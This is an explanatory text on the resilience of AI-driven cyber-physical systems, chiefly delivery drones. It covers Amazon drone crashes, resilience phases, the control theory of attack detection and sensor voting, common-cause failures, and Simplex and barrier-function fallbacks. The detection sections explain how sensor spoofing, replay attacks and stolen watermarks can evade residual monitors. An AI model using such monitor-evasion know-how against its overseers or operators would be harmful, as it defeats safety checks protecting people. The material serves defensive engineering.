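# Resilience of AI Systems with Physical and Virtual Parts

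## The physical half, the virtual half and what resilience means

In a cyber-physical AI system, AI software reads sensors and drives machinery, so computation and physical events continuously affect each other. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones and warehouse robots. Many of these systems are unmanned vehicles, meaning cars, aircraft, boats or ground robots with no driver or pilot on board. *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024), a report by the US president's science advisers (PCAST), uses "cyber-physical" more broadly for any physical system that relies on computing for such things as sensing, control or communication, which includes the electricity grid and the water supply.

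Such a system has a physical half, made of things a person could touch, and a virtual half of software, data and accounts. Either half can be damaged, and the damage can spread to the other. Resilience researchers study how the system can keep doing its most important work when that happens.

### A delivery drone and its operations centre

A delivery drone with a remote operations centre is a small system with both a physical and a virtual half. For example, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, Amazon's MK30 carries up to 5 pounds, cruises at up to 73 miles an hour, serves a radius of about 7.5 miles and flies no higher than 400 feet. It takes off vertically on six propellers, switches to winged flight, and drops the parcel from about 13 feet. At full speed, it can reach the edge of its service area in about six minutes.

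For most of that trip, nobody at the depot can see it. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that most commercial drones in the United States need an individual waiver for such flights. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a general rule, Part 108, to make them routine. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final version was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, with a deadline due that month. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*, operators of larger fleets or heavier aircraft would name an operations supervisor, who answers for compliance, and a flight coordinator, who oversees individual flights. Operations centre staff may also give remote assistance, which means answering a vehicle's queries or guiding it from a distance when its software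 cannot determine what to do.

The physical half of this service includes the airframe, motors, battery, radio and sensors. The sensors include cameras, a satellite-navigation receiver and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The physical half also includes the depot, chargers, operations centre and phone masts on the ground, and the power supply for them all. The virtual half includes a perception model, which picks out wires, people and clear ground in the camera images, and a planner, which chooses the path. It also includes the firmware (low-level software that runs the motors and battery), the maps, the operators' accounts, and the cloud services that handle orders and flight plans.

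*Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems* (Sheh, Geappen and Harriss) distinguishes the vehicle that flies from the whole system that supports it. It also notes that one aircraft holds several computers: a main processor, perhaps a graphics chip for vision, and small controllers for motors, battery and radios. Each runs its own software, and an organisation's usual IT tools cannot manage most of it.

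### From sensing to action

The two halves form a loop that runs many times a second. Sensors take measurements, and software combines them into a state estimate, the system's running calculation of where it is and what is happening. The planner uses that estimate to choose a course, and controllers turn the course into motor speeds. The drone moves, and its new position changes the next measurements.

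*Digital Guardians* (Bagchi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the same chain in driverless cars as perception, planning and control. Planning works on three timescales: the whole trip, the next few seconds, and fractions of a second. Control works in milliseconds, so it has to stay on board, because a wireless link may lag or drop out. For the same reason, a drone has to balance itself even though an operations centre can reroute it.

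Because each step takes its input from the one before, a small error can grow as it goes round the loop. On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing new software at its range in Pendleton, Oregon, when an MK30 drone's lidar gave a false altitude. The state estimate changed from flying to landed, and the software stopped the propellers 217 feet up, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). Each step after the lidar reading was reasonable given its input, since a drone on the ground should stop its propellers. Ignoring air resistance, a fall from that height takes 3.7 seconds and ends at about 80 miles an hour, so a person in the operations centre had almost no time to step in.

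There is good evidence that the software update was the cause, but not that rain contributed. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the record of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, which lists the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update. DroneDJ (2025), following Bloomberg, wrote that the update had made the lidar more sensitive, so that rain disrupted it. But FLYING notes that the NTSB, in its final report, found no rain in the area that day.

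Four minutes after the first crash, a second MK30 drone cut its motors at 183 feet. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several backups at once. Spare drones provide redundancy, but not against a fault in the software they all run.

### Resilience, robustness, security and safety

Resilience is a system's ability to maintain critical functions and safety when harmed, to recover, and to adapt afterwards. Bagchi and colleagues define it in almost the same way, but add that it must cover harms the designers did not plan for. Recovery need only be "just good enough" to preserve what is critical, since a full return to normal is rare in such cases.

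Robustness is narrower than resilience. It is the ability to keep working unchanged under disturbances the designers foresaw. Wind is the standard example for a drone, and Sheh and colleagues use it to show how robustness can mislead an operator. If an operator orders a drone to fly forward at 10 miles an hour into a 40-mile-an-hour headwind, the software compensates and the drone looks slow on the screen. But its airspeed is 50 miles an hour, perhaps close to its mechanical limit, and a sharp turn could throw it out of control. Better compensation makes the problem harder for the operator to notice until the software can no longer compensate.

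What happens after that point depends on the system's resilience. A fallback controller, a simple, well-tested controller that takes over when the main one becomes untrustworthy, might hold the drone level. The drone would then try to reach a minimal risk condition, the safest state a vehicle can reach when it cannot go on. For the MK30, this means landing on a clear spot that its own sensors identify. FLYING reports that one made such a landing in Waco, Texas, in November 2025 after clipping an internet cable, with damaged propellers and no injuries.

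Security is protection against people who intend harm or enter without authorization. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm to people and property, whatever the cause. A system can have one of these qualities without the other, or be safe without being resilient. A drone whose radio link nobody can break into may still hit a power line, and a company that grounds its fleet for a month after every storm is safe but not resilient. The concepts also overlap, since the US government definition of cybersecurity that Sheh and colleagues adopt includes restoring damaged systems, which is part of recovery.

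Reliability, or how seldom a component fails, also differs from resilience. PCAST's example is the FAA system that sends safety notices to pilots. When it failed in January 2023, about 9,000 flights were delayed because pilots could not take off without the notices. A resilient arrangement would have delivered the notices some other way while the system was down. PCAST also argues that strengthening only the part that broke can make matters worse, because people then trust it more and make more things depend on it.

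### The four phases and the cost of an interruption

In its glossary entry *cyber resiliency*, NIST, the US standards institute, divides resilience into four phases: anticipate, withstand, recover and adapt. A collision in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025 involved all four, and most of them went badly. The details come from NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the investigator's records.

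Amazon's ground crews tried to anticipate obstacles by scanning the area from rooftops twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The crews scanned at about 06:58 and found no obstacles. Between 07:30 and 08:00, workers on a site 1.25 miles from the depot put up a mobile crane. At 09:49, a drone flying its planned route at about 200 feet hit the boom. With scans at seven and noon, an obstacle that appears at a random moment in between goes unrecorded for two and a half hours on average.

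The service did not withstand the event either. A second drone struck the same crane at 09:58, according to the separate record of that crash in NTSB Reports (2025). The first had reached the crane less than two minutes after leaving the depot. If the second flew the same outbound route, it took off after the first had crashed.

Amazon began its recovery by pausing its Arizona drone flights while two federal agencies investigated, Shepardson reported for Reuters. AvBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane* reports that the company then promised to adapt with new procedures for moving obstacles, and expressed confidence that neither the drones nor their supporting technology had been at fault. Even if every component worked to specification, the combination of aircraft, scan timetable and flight plan led two drones to hit the same crane. That fits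 Bagchi and colleagues' view that resilience is a property of the whole system rather than of any one part.

Engineers often draw the phases as a curve of performance over time. It runs level, drops when harm strikes, stays low for a while and climbs back. The area between the normal level and the curve is the lost service. If P₀ is normal performance and P(t) is performance at time t, the loss is the integral of P₀ − P(t) from the start of the trouble to full recovery. For a sudden drop, a flat bottom and a straight climb, this reduces to:

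lost service = (normal rate − lowest rate) × (hours at the lowest rate + half the hours of climbing back)

In a hypothetical fleet, ten drones each make four deliveries an hour, for a total of 40. A faulty update grounds every drone that has installed it.

| How the company handles the update | Lowest rate per hour | Hours at that rate | Hours to climb back | Deliveries lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
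| All ten drones install it at once | 0 | 2 | 2 | 40 × 3 = 120 |
| Five drones install it first | 20 | 2 | 2 | 20 × 3 = 60 |
| All ten install it, but staff have rehearsed the repair | 0 | 1 | 1 | 40 × 1.5 = 60 |

Withstanding better and recovering faster each halve the loss, but they are not equally good. In the last case nothing flies for an hour, while the half-updated fleet can keep carrying urgent medicine and let the groceries wait. Dropping less important functions to keep the critical ones is called graceful degradation, and a simple count of deliveries does not reflect it. PCAST proposes a "bounded impact" target that would, under which no more than X people go without a given service for more than Y days. This target limits the depth and length of an interruption separately.

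The curve also does not measure injuries. A fleet that kept flying on the faulty update would show no dip until an aircraft fell, so safety needs a separate limit.

### Four hazards

Four kinds of event can start the drop.

- **Cyber-attack**: someone deliberately interferes with software, data or signals. Besides breaking into accounts, this includes spoofing, which is feeding a sensor a false signal that it accepts as real, and jamming, which is drowning a radio or satellite signal in noise so that nobody can use it.
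- **Physical attack**: someone deliberately uses force or contact, for example by shooting at a drone, stealing it or setting fire to the depot.
- **Misuse**: someone uses the system outside what its designers intended, deliberately or by mistake. A member of staff might watch a neighbour through the drone's camera, or a packer might load a parcel that is too heavy.
- **Accident or disaster**: harm that nobody intended, from a software fault to a crane, a flood or a power cut.

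These categories sort events by intention and means, which matters to police, insurers and courts but helps an operator much less in the first minutes. A false position on the screen could come from a spoofer, a broken receiver or a mistyped setting, and in every case the drone needs somewhere safe to land.

### How harm crosses between the halves

A second way of sorting follows the path of the harm. In their 2013 paper *Taxonomy for Description of Cross-Domain Attacks on CPS*, Yampolskiy, Horvath and colleagues separated what an attacker manipulates from what is harmed as a result. Each can be virtual or physical, which gives four combinations. They devised the scheme for attacks, but it works just as well for accidents and misuse, since the path does not depend on anyone's motive.

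| | Virtual effect | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Virtual cause** | An intruder with a stolen password alters the delivery map | A software update produces a false altitude, and the drone falls |
| **Physical cause** | A new crane makes the obstacle map wrong | A thrown stone breaks a propeller, and the drone falls |

Harm can also pass through several cells, because a part harmed in one step can cause harm in the next. Yampolskiy and colleagues trace this in Stuxnet, malicious software that reportedly damaged over 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. False commands made the centrifuges spin at the wrong speeds, a virtual cause with a physical effect. The resulting vibration could then wear out or break the machines, a physical cause with a physical effect. In an earlier analysis of a remote-controlled drone, the same team considered only attacks by cyber means and found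 that about a third of them crossed between the virtual and physical halves. This share is based on possible attacks on one aircraft, so it suggests that a single design can contain many crossings but doesn't measure how often real attackers use them.

If the delivery company spends its whole protection budget on the virtual half, on strong passwords, encrypted links and checks on every update, it deals with much of the top row. But the crane still makes the map wrong, and a spoofed satellite signal can still enter through an antenna designed to receive outside signals. If the company spends the money on fences, guards and a tougher airframe instead, an update can still stop the motors in mid-air. The FAA's proposed rule covers both halves. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, it includes a duty to prevent unauthorised access to drone systems, networks and facilities.

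Two good protection teams can still miss a failure that crosses between the physical and virtual halves if each team checks only its own half. The Tolleson collision began with a physical object, involved an out-of-date picture of the area and ended in a physical crash. Security staff looking for an intruder and mechanics looking for a worn part would both have found nothing. More frequent scans might have prevented the crash, as might an onboard sensor that could override the flight plan.

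Harm can also spread from the physical half to the virtual half. Sheh and colleagues describe police drones that wait in weatherproof pods on rooftops and connect to the emergency dispatch system. An attacker may target a drone only because it is the least-protected device on the network. Someone who climbed up to a pod could tamper with the hardware and use its connection to reach the dispatch records.

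*SoK* (2025), a review of failures in drones, driverless cars, factories and medical devices, lists weaknesses that recur in all of them: unwarranted trust in sensors, sensitivity to timing, mismatches between models and firmware, and too little evidence for investigators after a failure. The first three arise largely where the physical and virtual halves join. The lack of evidence makes it hard to establish which of the four hazards caused a drone to crash.

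## Theory of detecting attacks and using backups

A drone's software has no direct access to the true value of what a sensor measures, so it can look for false readings only by comparing the sensor's output with a prediction or with other sensors. Control theorists have proved limits on what each comparison can reveal, and better software cannot remove those limits.

### Comparing measurements with predictions

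Engineers describe the machine with two equations. In the form that Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues use in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, they are:

xₖ₊₁ = A xₖ + B uₖ + wₖ

yₖ = C xₖ + vₖ

The first equation is the plant equation. Control engineers call the machine being controlled the "plant". The state x is a list of numbers such as the drone's position and speed, u is the command to the motors, and k counts time steps. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, B describes the effect of commands, and w is random disturbances such as gusts. The second equation is the measurement equation, where y is the list of sensor readings, C relates them to the state, and v is sensor noise.

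From its last state estimate and last command, the software predicts the next state, x̂ₖ, and therefore the next reading, C x̂ₖ. The residual is the measured value minus the predicted one:

zₖ = yₖ − C x̂ₖ

A Kalman filter, the standard estimator for such systems, then shifts the state estimate by a fraction of the residual, using a smaller fraction when the sensor is noisier.

In normal operation, the residuals scatter around zero with a known spread, so an unusually large one suggests trouble, and the software raises an alarm when a residual exceeds a set threshold. Suppose the position residual has a standard deviation of 1.5 metres and the software computes ten residuals a second. An alarm set at three standard deviations, or 4.5 metres, goes off falsely on 0.27% of readings, or once every 37 seconds on average. At five standard deviations, false alarms come about once in two days of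 flying, but a sudden 7-metre error can go undetected. A common refinement, the chi-squared detector, squares the last several residuals, scales them by their expected spread and compares the sum with a threshold, which still has to balance false alarms against missed attacks.

This check is still needed when the sensor's data is encrypted. Weerakkody and colleagues point out that someone can heat a temperature sensor locally, and the false reading then travels over a secure link.

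### Attacks that match a normal run

The basic limit on detection comes from Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, which appeared in a journal in 2013. They proved that an attack is undetectable exactly when its measurements match those of some normal run. In symbols, for all times t:

y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t)

If a system that starts in state x₁ under an attack u produces the same readings as it would from some other starting state x₂ with no attack, any monitor that uses only those readings must give the same answer in both cases. To distinguish the two cases, the defender needs another measurement or independent knowledge of the starting state.

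Suppose a spoofer wants to move a drone hovering over a garden. The spoofer makes the false satellite position drift by 0.1 metres a second, or 1 centimetre between readings, so it is 30 metres off after five minutes. The controller corrects for the apparent drift by flying the drone 30 metres the other way, while the screen in the operations centre still shows it over the garden. If the filter shifts its estimate by a twentieth of each residual, the residual settles at 20 centimetres, far below the 4.5-metre alarm threshold.

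A detector could still catch this version by averaging residuals. Averaging 600 of them, a minute's worth, reduces the noise from 1.5 metres to about 6 centimetres, so a steady 20 centimetres stands out. But if the filter also estimates the wind, the spoofed readings are identical to those from a drone in a wind 0.1 metres a second stronger. The filter attributes the drift to wind and the residual fades to zero, as Weerakkody and colleagues prove for attacks of this kind, so averaging for longer doesn't help. A camera pointed at the ground would reveal the attack, because it would show the ground moving beneath a drone that was supposedly stationary.

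Pasqualetti and colleagues also compared two kinds of monitor. A monitor that checks each moment's readings separately cannot detect any attack that changes only the physical state, because the readings still agree with one another. A monitor that also uses the plant equation is much harder to evade, because an attacker's false readings must obey the physics at every instant, but attackers can still evade it. In simulations, the team destabilised a small power grid and stole water from a reservoir without detection.

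The theorem assumes an attacker who knows the equations and the full state at all times and has unlimited computing power. Few real attackers come close, so the theorem is better read as a worst-case limit than as a forecast. However, the basic theorem leaves out noise, which helps attackers because they can stay undetected with signals that only have to fit the noise's statistics.

### Replayed measurements and secret test signals

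An attacker who doesn't know the system's equations can still use a replay attack, which means recording the sensor readings during normal operation and playing them back while doing harm. Sinopoli, in *TRUST Security Seminar*, compares this to intruders who replay a security video during a break-in. Stuxnet used this method against the Iranian centrifuges. According to *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016), it recorded 21 seconds of sensor values before each attack and looped them, so that neither the alarm software nor the control room staff detected the attack.

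Replay does not work on every system. The filter's estimate at the time of the attack differs from its estimate at the time of the recording, and the attack works only if this difference decays before it triggers an alarm. For a common type of controller, the difference decays when the matrix (A + BL)(I − KC) is stable, where L is the controller's gain, K is the filter's gain and I is the identity matrix.

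Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a remedy in 2009 called physical watermarking. The controller adds a small, secret, random command Δu to the command u* that it would otherwise give:

u = u* + Δu

A real drone wobbles slightly in response to each random command, and the wobble appears in its readings. A recording contains the wobbles from earlier commands, so it does not match the current ones and the residual grows. Computer security uses the same method with a nonce, a random number that one machine sends to another to check that the reply is fresh.

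Watermarking makes control worse. Weerakkody and colleagues simulated a process with four water tanks and two pumps, averaging over 1,000 trials. A stronger watermark exposed replays more often but raised the control cost, a combined penalty on errors and effort. In one of their demonstrations, the control cost rose by 30% with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, treat this as an optimisation problem, in which the designer accepts some loss of control performance and seeks the highest detection rate possible for that loss. On a drone, a watermark would make flight rougher and use some battery charge.

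Watermarking does not help detect the omniscient attacker. In a linear system, the responses to different inputs add up, so an attack whose effect on the readings looks normal without a watermark still looks normal with one. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved this for every secret test signal and concluded that replay is not the worst case. The drifting position would also go undetected if the spoofer tracked the drone and added the drift to its true position, since the readings would still show the expected wobble.

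The watermark also has to stay secret, because an attacker who knows the equations and can read the commands can simulate the right response. Weerakkody and colleagues describe how an insider could estimate past watermarks from old data, work out the settings of a weak random-number generator and predict every later watermark. As a stronger defence, they propose attaching an extra subsystem whose behaviour changes in a secret sequence, and measuring that too. In simulation, an attacker who knew the sequence could shift the water levels significantly without detection, while one who knew only its statistics was easy to spot. They had not yet built the hardware.

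### Outvoting corrupted sensors

Software can also check sensors against one another. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012; journal version 2014), Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi studied when software can recover a system's true state despite false readings from some sensors. Their model has no noise. An attacker controls a fixed set of up to q sensors and can make them report anything, and the software does not know which sensors these are.

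Recovery within T time steps is possible exactly when, for every nonzero z:

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2q

Here z is the difference between two possible states of the system. Each "supp" is the set of sensors whose readings would differ between those states at a given step, and the bars count the sensors in the combined set. So for any two possible states, more than 2q sensors must have readings that differ at one or more steps.

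To see where the 2q comes from, suppose that only two sensors can distinguish an altitude of 60 metres from an altitude of zero, and the attacker controls one of them. One sensor reads 60 and the other reads 0. The drone could be at 60 metres with the second sensor compromised, or on the ground with the first compromised, so the software can detect the conflict but cannot tell which reading is correct.

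With a third altimeter, the software can identify a single false reading. All three altimeters respond to any difference in altitude, and 3 is more than 2 × 1, so the system can tolerate one corrupted sensor. If the readings are 60, 60 and 0, one false sensor is enough to explain them at an altitude of 60, while any other altitude would require at least two. But if two corrupted sensors both read zero, the explanation with the fewest false sensors is that the uncorrupted one is wrong. The software then treats the drone as landed, and if it stops the propellers, the result is the same as at Pendleton. If the two corrupted sensors disagree, with readings of 60, 0 and 200, the software can detect a fault but can't determine the drone's altitude.

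In general, fewer than half the sensors can be corrupted, which means at most one out of three or four, or two out of five. Fawzi and colleagues show that almost all systems reach this maximum, but "almost all" has a technical meaning here and can leave out ordinary machines. One example is a drone with two position sensors and three speed sensors. If its position is wrong by a constant 30 metres, its speed readings do not change, so only two of the five sensors respond. The scheme needs more than two to respond in order to handle one corrupted sensor, so a single corrupted position sensor is enough to defeat it. A designer therefore has to count the sensors that can reveal each kind of error rather than rely on the total.

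Finding the smallest set of false sensors is also NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of sensors grows. A brute-force search covers 8 subsets for three sensors and over a billion for 30. Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of sensors involved, but it can tolerate fewer corrupted sensors in some systems. For three altimeters, their method picks the middle reading.

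### Backups that fail together

The number q depends on what the sensors share. If three altimeters run the same firmware, one malicious update corrupts all three, and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. An accidental fault in something the sensors share has the same effect, as in the two MK30 crashes at Pendleton.

Suppose a drone has two navigation channels, each of which fails on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same flight once in a million (0.001 × 0.001). The standard correction is the β-factor model, which dates from 1974 and the nuclear industry. It splits each channel's failure rate λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a part with a shared cause, βλ. With β at 5%:

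both fail = 0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

That is about 5 in 100,000, or 50 times the figure for independent channels. Nearly all of it comes from the shared causes, so the obvious improvements help less than they seem to.

| Arrangement | All channels fail, if independent | All channels fail, if 5% of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two channels, each failing once in 1,000 flights | 1 in a million | 5.1 in 100,000 |
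| A third identical channel added | 1 in a billion | 5.0 in 100,000 |
| Two channels, each ten times more reliable | 1 in 100 million | 5.0 in a million |

In the β-factor model, a third copy of the same equipment adds almost no protection, but halving the share of failures with a common cause halves the risk. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat) reports that the model suits pairs but makes larger groups look less reliable than they have proved in practice, because not every shared cause disables every copy. The review found 20 versions of the model, several of which correct for this. IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, recommends the β-factor approach.

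The assumption of independence is tempting partly because it greatly reduces the testing required. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million flights, an operator needs about 3 million flights without a failure. If the system has two independent channels, the operator only needs to show that each fails less than once in 1,000 flights, which takes about 3,700 failure-free flights per channel. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) gives the formula for this calculation and tests whether neural networks meet the assumption.

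Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks to classify small images and found that their errors were not independent, even when the training data, architecture and starting weights varied. Among the most diverse networks, the correlation between errors was still close to 0.60. If the same correlation held for the two navigation channels, both would fail on about 6 flights in 10,000, which is 600 times as often as if they failed independently. It may not hold, since the experiments used simple academic datasets and a drone's failures are much rarer. Training the networks to make different errors could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it also made each network less accurate. Giving them views from different simulated sensors worked better, though still not well enough to justify the smaller test.

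The finding is consistent with older work on conventional software. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes experiments, sponsored by NASA and the nuclear industry among others, in which separately designed programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, though diversity still brought significant gains. Language models also make correlated errors, which matters if one model checks another's plans. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests, and more accurate models had more correlated errors.

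Measured values of the shared fraction come mostly from nuclear plants. Using data from 2006–2020, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that about 1% of failures to start in paired motor-driven pumps involved both pumps. For failures with environmental causes, such as heat, debris or fire, the figure was about 3.5%. These estimates are getting harder to make because shared-cause events across US plants fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. Ma and colleagues were still exploring how to estimate such figures for digital control systems. The 5% for a drone is therefore an illustration, and using it in a safety case would require evidence.

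Using different kinds of sensor is the usual way to avoid shared causes of failure. Sunlight, for example, can blind a camera without affecting radar. But *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes radar and lidar failing together because the algorithms for both sometimes struggle to separate a stationary object from its background. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds faults that arise before the software combines the sensor data, such as frozen or late frames, and calibration errors, which make objects appear in the wrong place while every sensor seems healthy. Shared causes can also be far from the vehicle, as with the strikes on Gulf data centres described in a later section.

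Designers can measure some of this dependence directly. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents records of whether the camera or the lidar found each of 400,000 objects. Engineers can use these records to estimate how far to rely on each sensor at each location around the car. This is more useful than a single accuracy score or a label such as "rain", because a camera may find one pedestrian in a rainy frame and miss another. The records cover only three sets of sensors and one pair of detection programs, and do not yet include radar.

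### When the assumptions fail

The detection results depend on a correct physical model, but real machines drift from their models. *SoK* lists payloads and battery depletion, which change how a drone responds, as well as mechanical wear, unreliable communication, and noise that rarely has the bell-shaped distribution the filters assume. When an MK30 releases a 5-pound parcel, its dynamics change suddenly, and if the software still uses the old weight, the residual jumps without any attack. Raising the threshold to stop these false alarms also lets larger spoofing attacks go undetected.

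The voting theorem assumes a limit on the number of corrupted sensors. That limit cannot be derived mathematically because it depends on how the company buys parts, signs updates and separates power supplies. The assumption that the set of corrupted sensors stays fixed is easier to defend. Taking over a sensor usually takes far longer than computing an estimate, and Fawzi and colleagues argue that an attacker has little reason to give up control of one.

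Learned perception is harder to analyze. For a satellite receiver, C can be a simple matrix. For a camera, the measurement equation would have to predict every pixel from the drone's position, including shadows and any objects in view. Engineers instead train a neural network to estimate the position from the image, and no equation describes when that network will be wrong.

*Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) extends the theory of undetectable attacks to systems that combine cameras with physical sensors. It allows for nonlinear motion and any anomaly detector, including learned ones, and gives conditions under which an attacker can force the machine into an unsafe state without detection. The risk is greatest when the machine would quickly become unstable without control and the controller quickly restores its balance, as is the case for many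 drones. An attacker who can estimate the state accurately enough can bring the probability of staying hidden as close to one as they like.

Some recent work replaces the exact measurement equation with a limit on the perception error. *GUARDIAN* (2026) develops a safety filter for systems under adversarial attack, which restricts commands that could lead to danger. It assumes that each number in the neural network's state estimate is wrong by no more than a fixed amount, which engineers determine and verify after training. *VISION-SLS* (2026) plans the route and the controller together, and can send a vehicle through places where its perception is more accurate. In a test modelled on one-tenth-scale driverless cars, it kept the car safe in 100% of runs, compared with 93% for an earlier method. The guarantee holds only if the error limit is valid.

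*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) instead corrects the perception output while the system runs. It relies on experts to name the environmental factors that matter most, so an attacker can choose a factor that the experts left out.

An error limit is much easier to obtain than a model of every pixel and is probably the most promising way to extend the guarantees to learned perception. But engineers have to estimate it from data, and Bagchi and colleagues note that data on catastrophic failures barely exist. Engineers could choose a very cautious limit, but it soon becomes too large to use. A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. If its measured sideways position might be wrong by a metre, no controller can guarantee that it will stay in the lane.

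## Theory of safe fallback and recovery

The vehicle is still moving when a detector raises an alarm, so something has to control it. People are usually too slow to help. Cardenas notes in *Request for Information on the National Cyber-Physical Systems Resilience Plan* that analysts can take hours or days to restore a system after an attack, while a driverless car may hit pedestrians before a remote operator can step in. The vehicle therefore needs an automatic response that its designers have worked out in advance and preferably proved safe.

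### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha described the best-known design, Simplex, in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, later explained the idea with two sorting programs. One is fast, but nobody can prove that it always works. The other, bubble sort, is slow but simple enough to prove correct. The computer runs the fast program first and lets it reorder the items but not change, add or delete any. It then checks in one quick pass whether the list is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the computer uses bubble sort instead, so the output is always correct even when the fast program fails.

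A vehicle's commands are harder to check, because there is often no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha proposes checking where the command would leave the vehicle. If a simple controller could still recover from there, the command is safe to carry out, even if it is a poor one.

A Simplex system has a capable but unproven controller (often a neural network), a simple proven fallback controller, a monitor and a switch. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give a switching rule that runs at every time step:

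1. The unproven controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor uses a model of the vehicle to predict the state that the command would lead to.
3. If that state is in the safe set, the switch passes the command on to the motors.
4. If it is not, the switch sends the fallback controller's command instead.

A state belongs to the safe set only if the fallback controller can keep the vehicle safe from then on. This excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. Such a car has not crashed yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

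This definition makes the proof short. Suppose the vehicle is in the safe set. If the monitor accepts the command, the next state is also in the set, because the monitor has checked it. If the monitor rejects the command, the fallback controller keeps the vehicle in the set by definition. The vehicle therefore never leaves the safe set. The proof does not depend on how the unproven controller works, so engineers can retrain or replace that controller without repeating the proof.

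The simple part of a system still depends on the rest of it. Sha lists three properties that engineers have to verify: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, the simple part always runs on time, and it works correctly despite every fault the design allows for. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

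Simplex also offers a way to avoid backups that fail together. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, lecture slides on the 2001 article, Foo says Sha showed that dividing development effort among several diverse programs can raise or lower reliability. A simple, reliable core matters more than the degree of diversity.

The difficult part is finding the safe set. Engineers can compute it in advance, or the vehicle can simulate its own recovery during operation and check that the path is clear. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters use the second method in Auto GCAS, a system that prevents crashes into the ground and treats the pilot as the unproven controller. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

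The fallback controller may not need a proof of safety if the vehicle checks each recovery path as it goes. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that these checks can replace such a proof, so even a neural network can serve as the fallback. If the controller fails to find a new safe path, the vehicle can follow the last one that passed. But Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, warn that a small onboard computer may not finish the checks before the next command is due. They instead compute safe sets for several fallback controllers at the design stage, and the vehicle selects among them according to current conditions.

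### Safety filters and control barrier functions

Simplex replaces the whole command, so an intervention can be abrupt. A safety filter changes the command only as much as safety requires. Many filters use a control barrier function, h(x), which is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For a vehicle whose state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u under a command u, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that in every state at least one available command satisfies:

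∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes under that command. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, and engineers often set α(h) to a constant multiple of h. The inequality limits how fast the safety margin h can shrink, and this limit falls as the margin gets smaller, reaching zero at the edge, where h is zero.

A vehicle that starts in the safe set is guaranteed to stay there as long as its commands satisfy the inequality. If a gust pushes it outside, h becomes negative and the inequality forces h to rise, so the vehicle moves back toward the safe set. The theorem requires, among other technical conditions, that the commands do not jump as the state changes. It also assumes that the model of the vehicle is right and that the software's estimate of the state is correct.

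The filter takes the command that the main controller wants, u_des, and finds the nearest one that satisfies the inequality:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Suppose a drone is h metres from the boundary of its permitted area and approaching it at u metres per second. The distance shrinks at the rate u, so with α(h) = 0.5h the inequality becomes u ≤ 0.5h. The drone may approach at up to 10 m/s from 20 metres away, but only up to 2 m/s from 4 metres. If the planner commands 6 m/s at 4 metres, the filter reduces it to 2 m/s. It leaves a command of 1 m/s unchanged.

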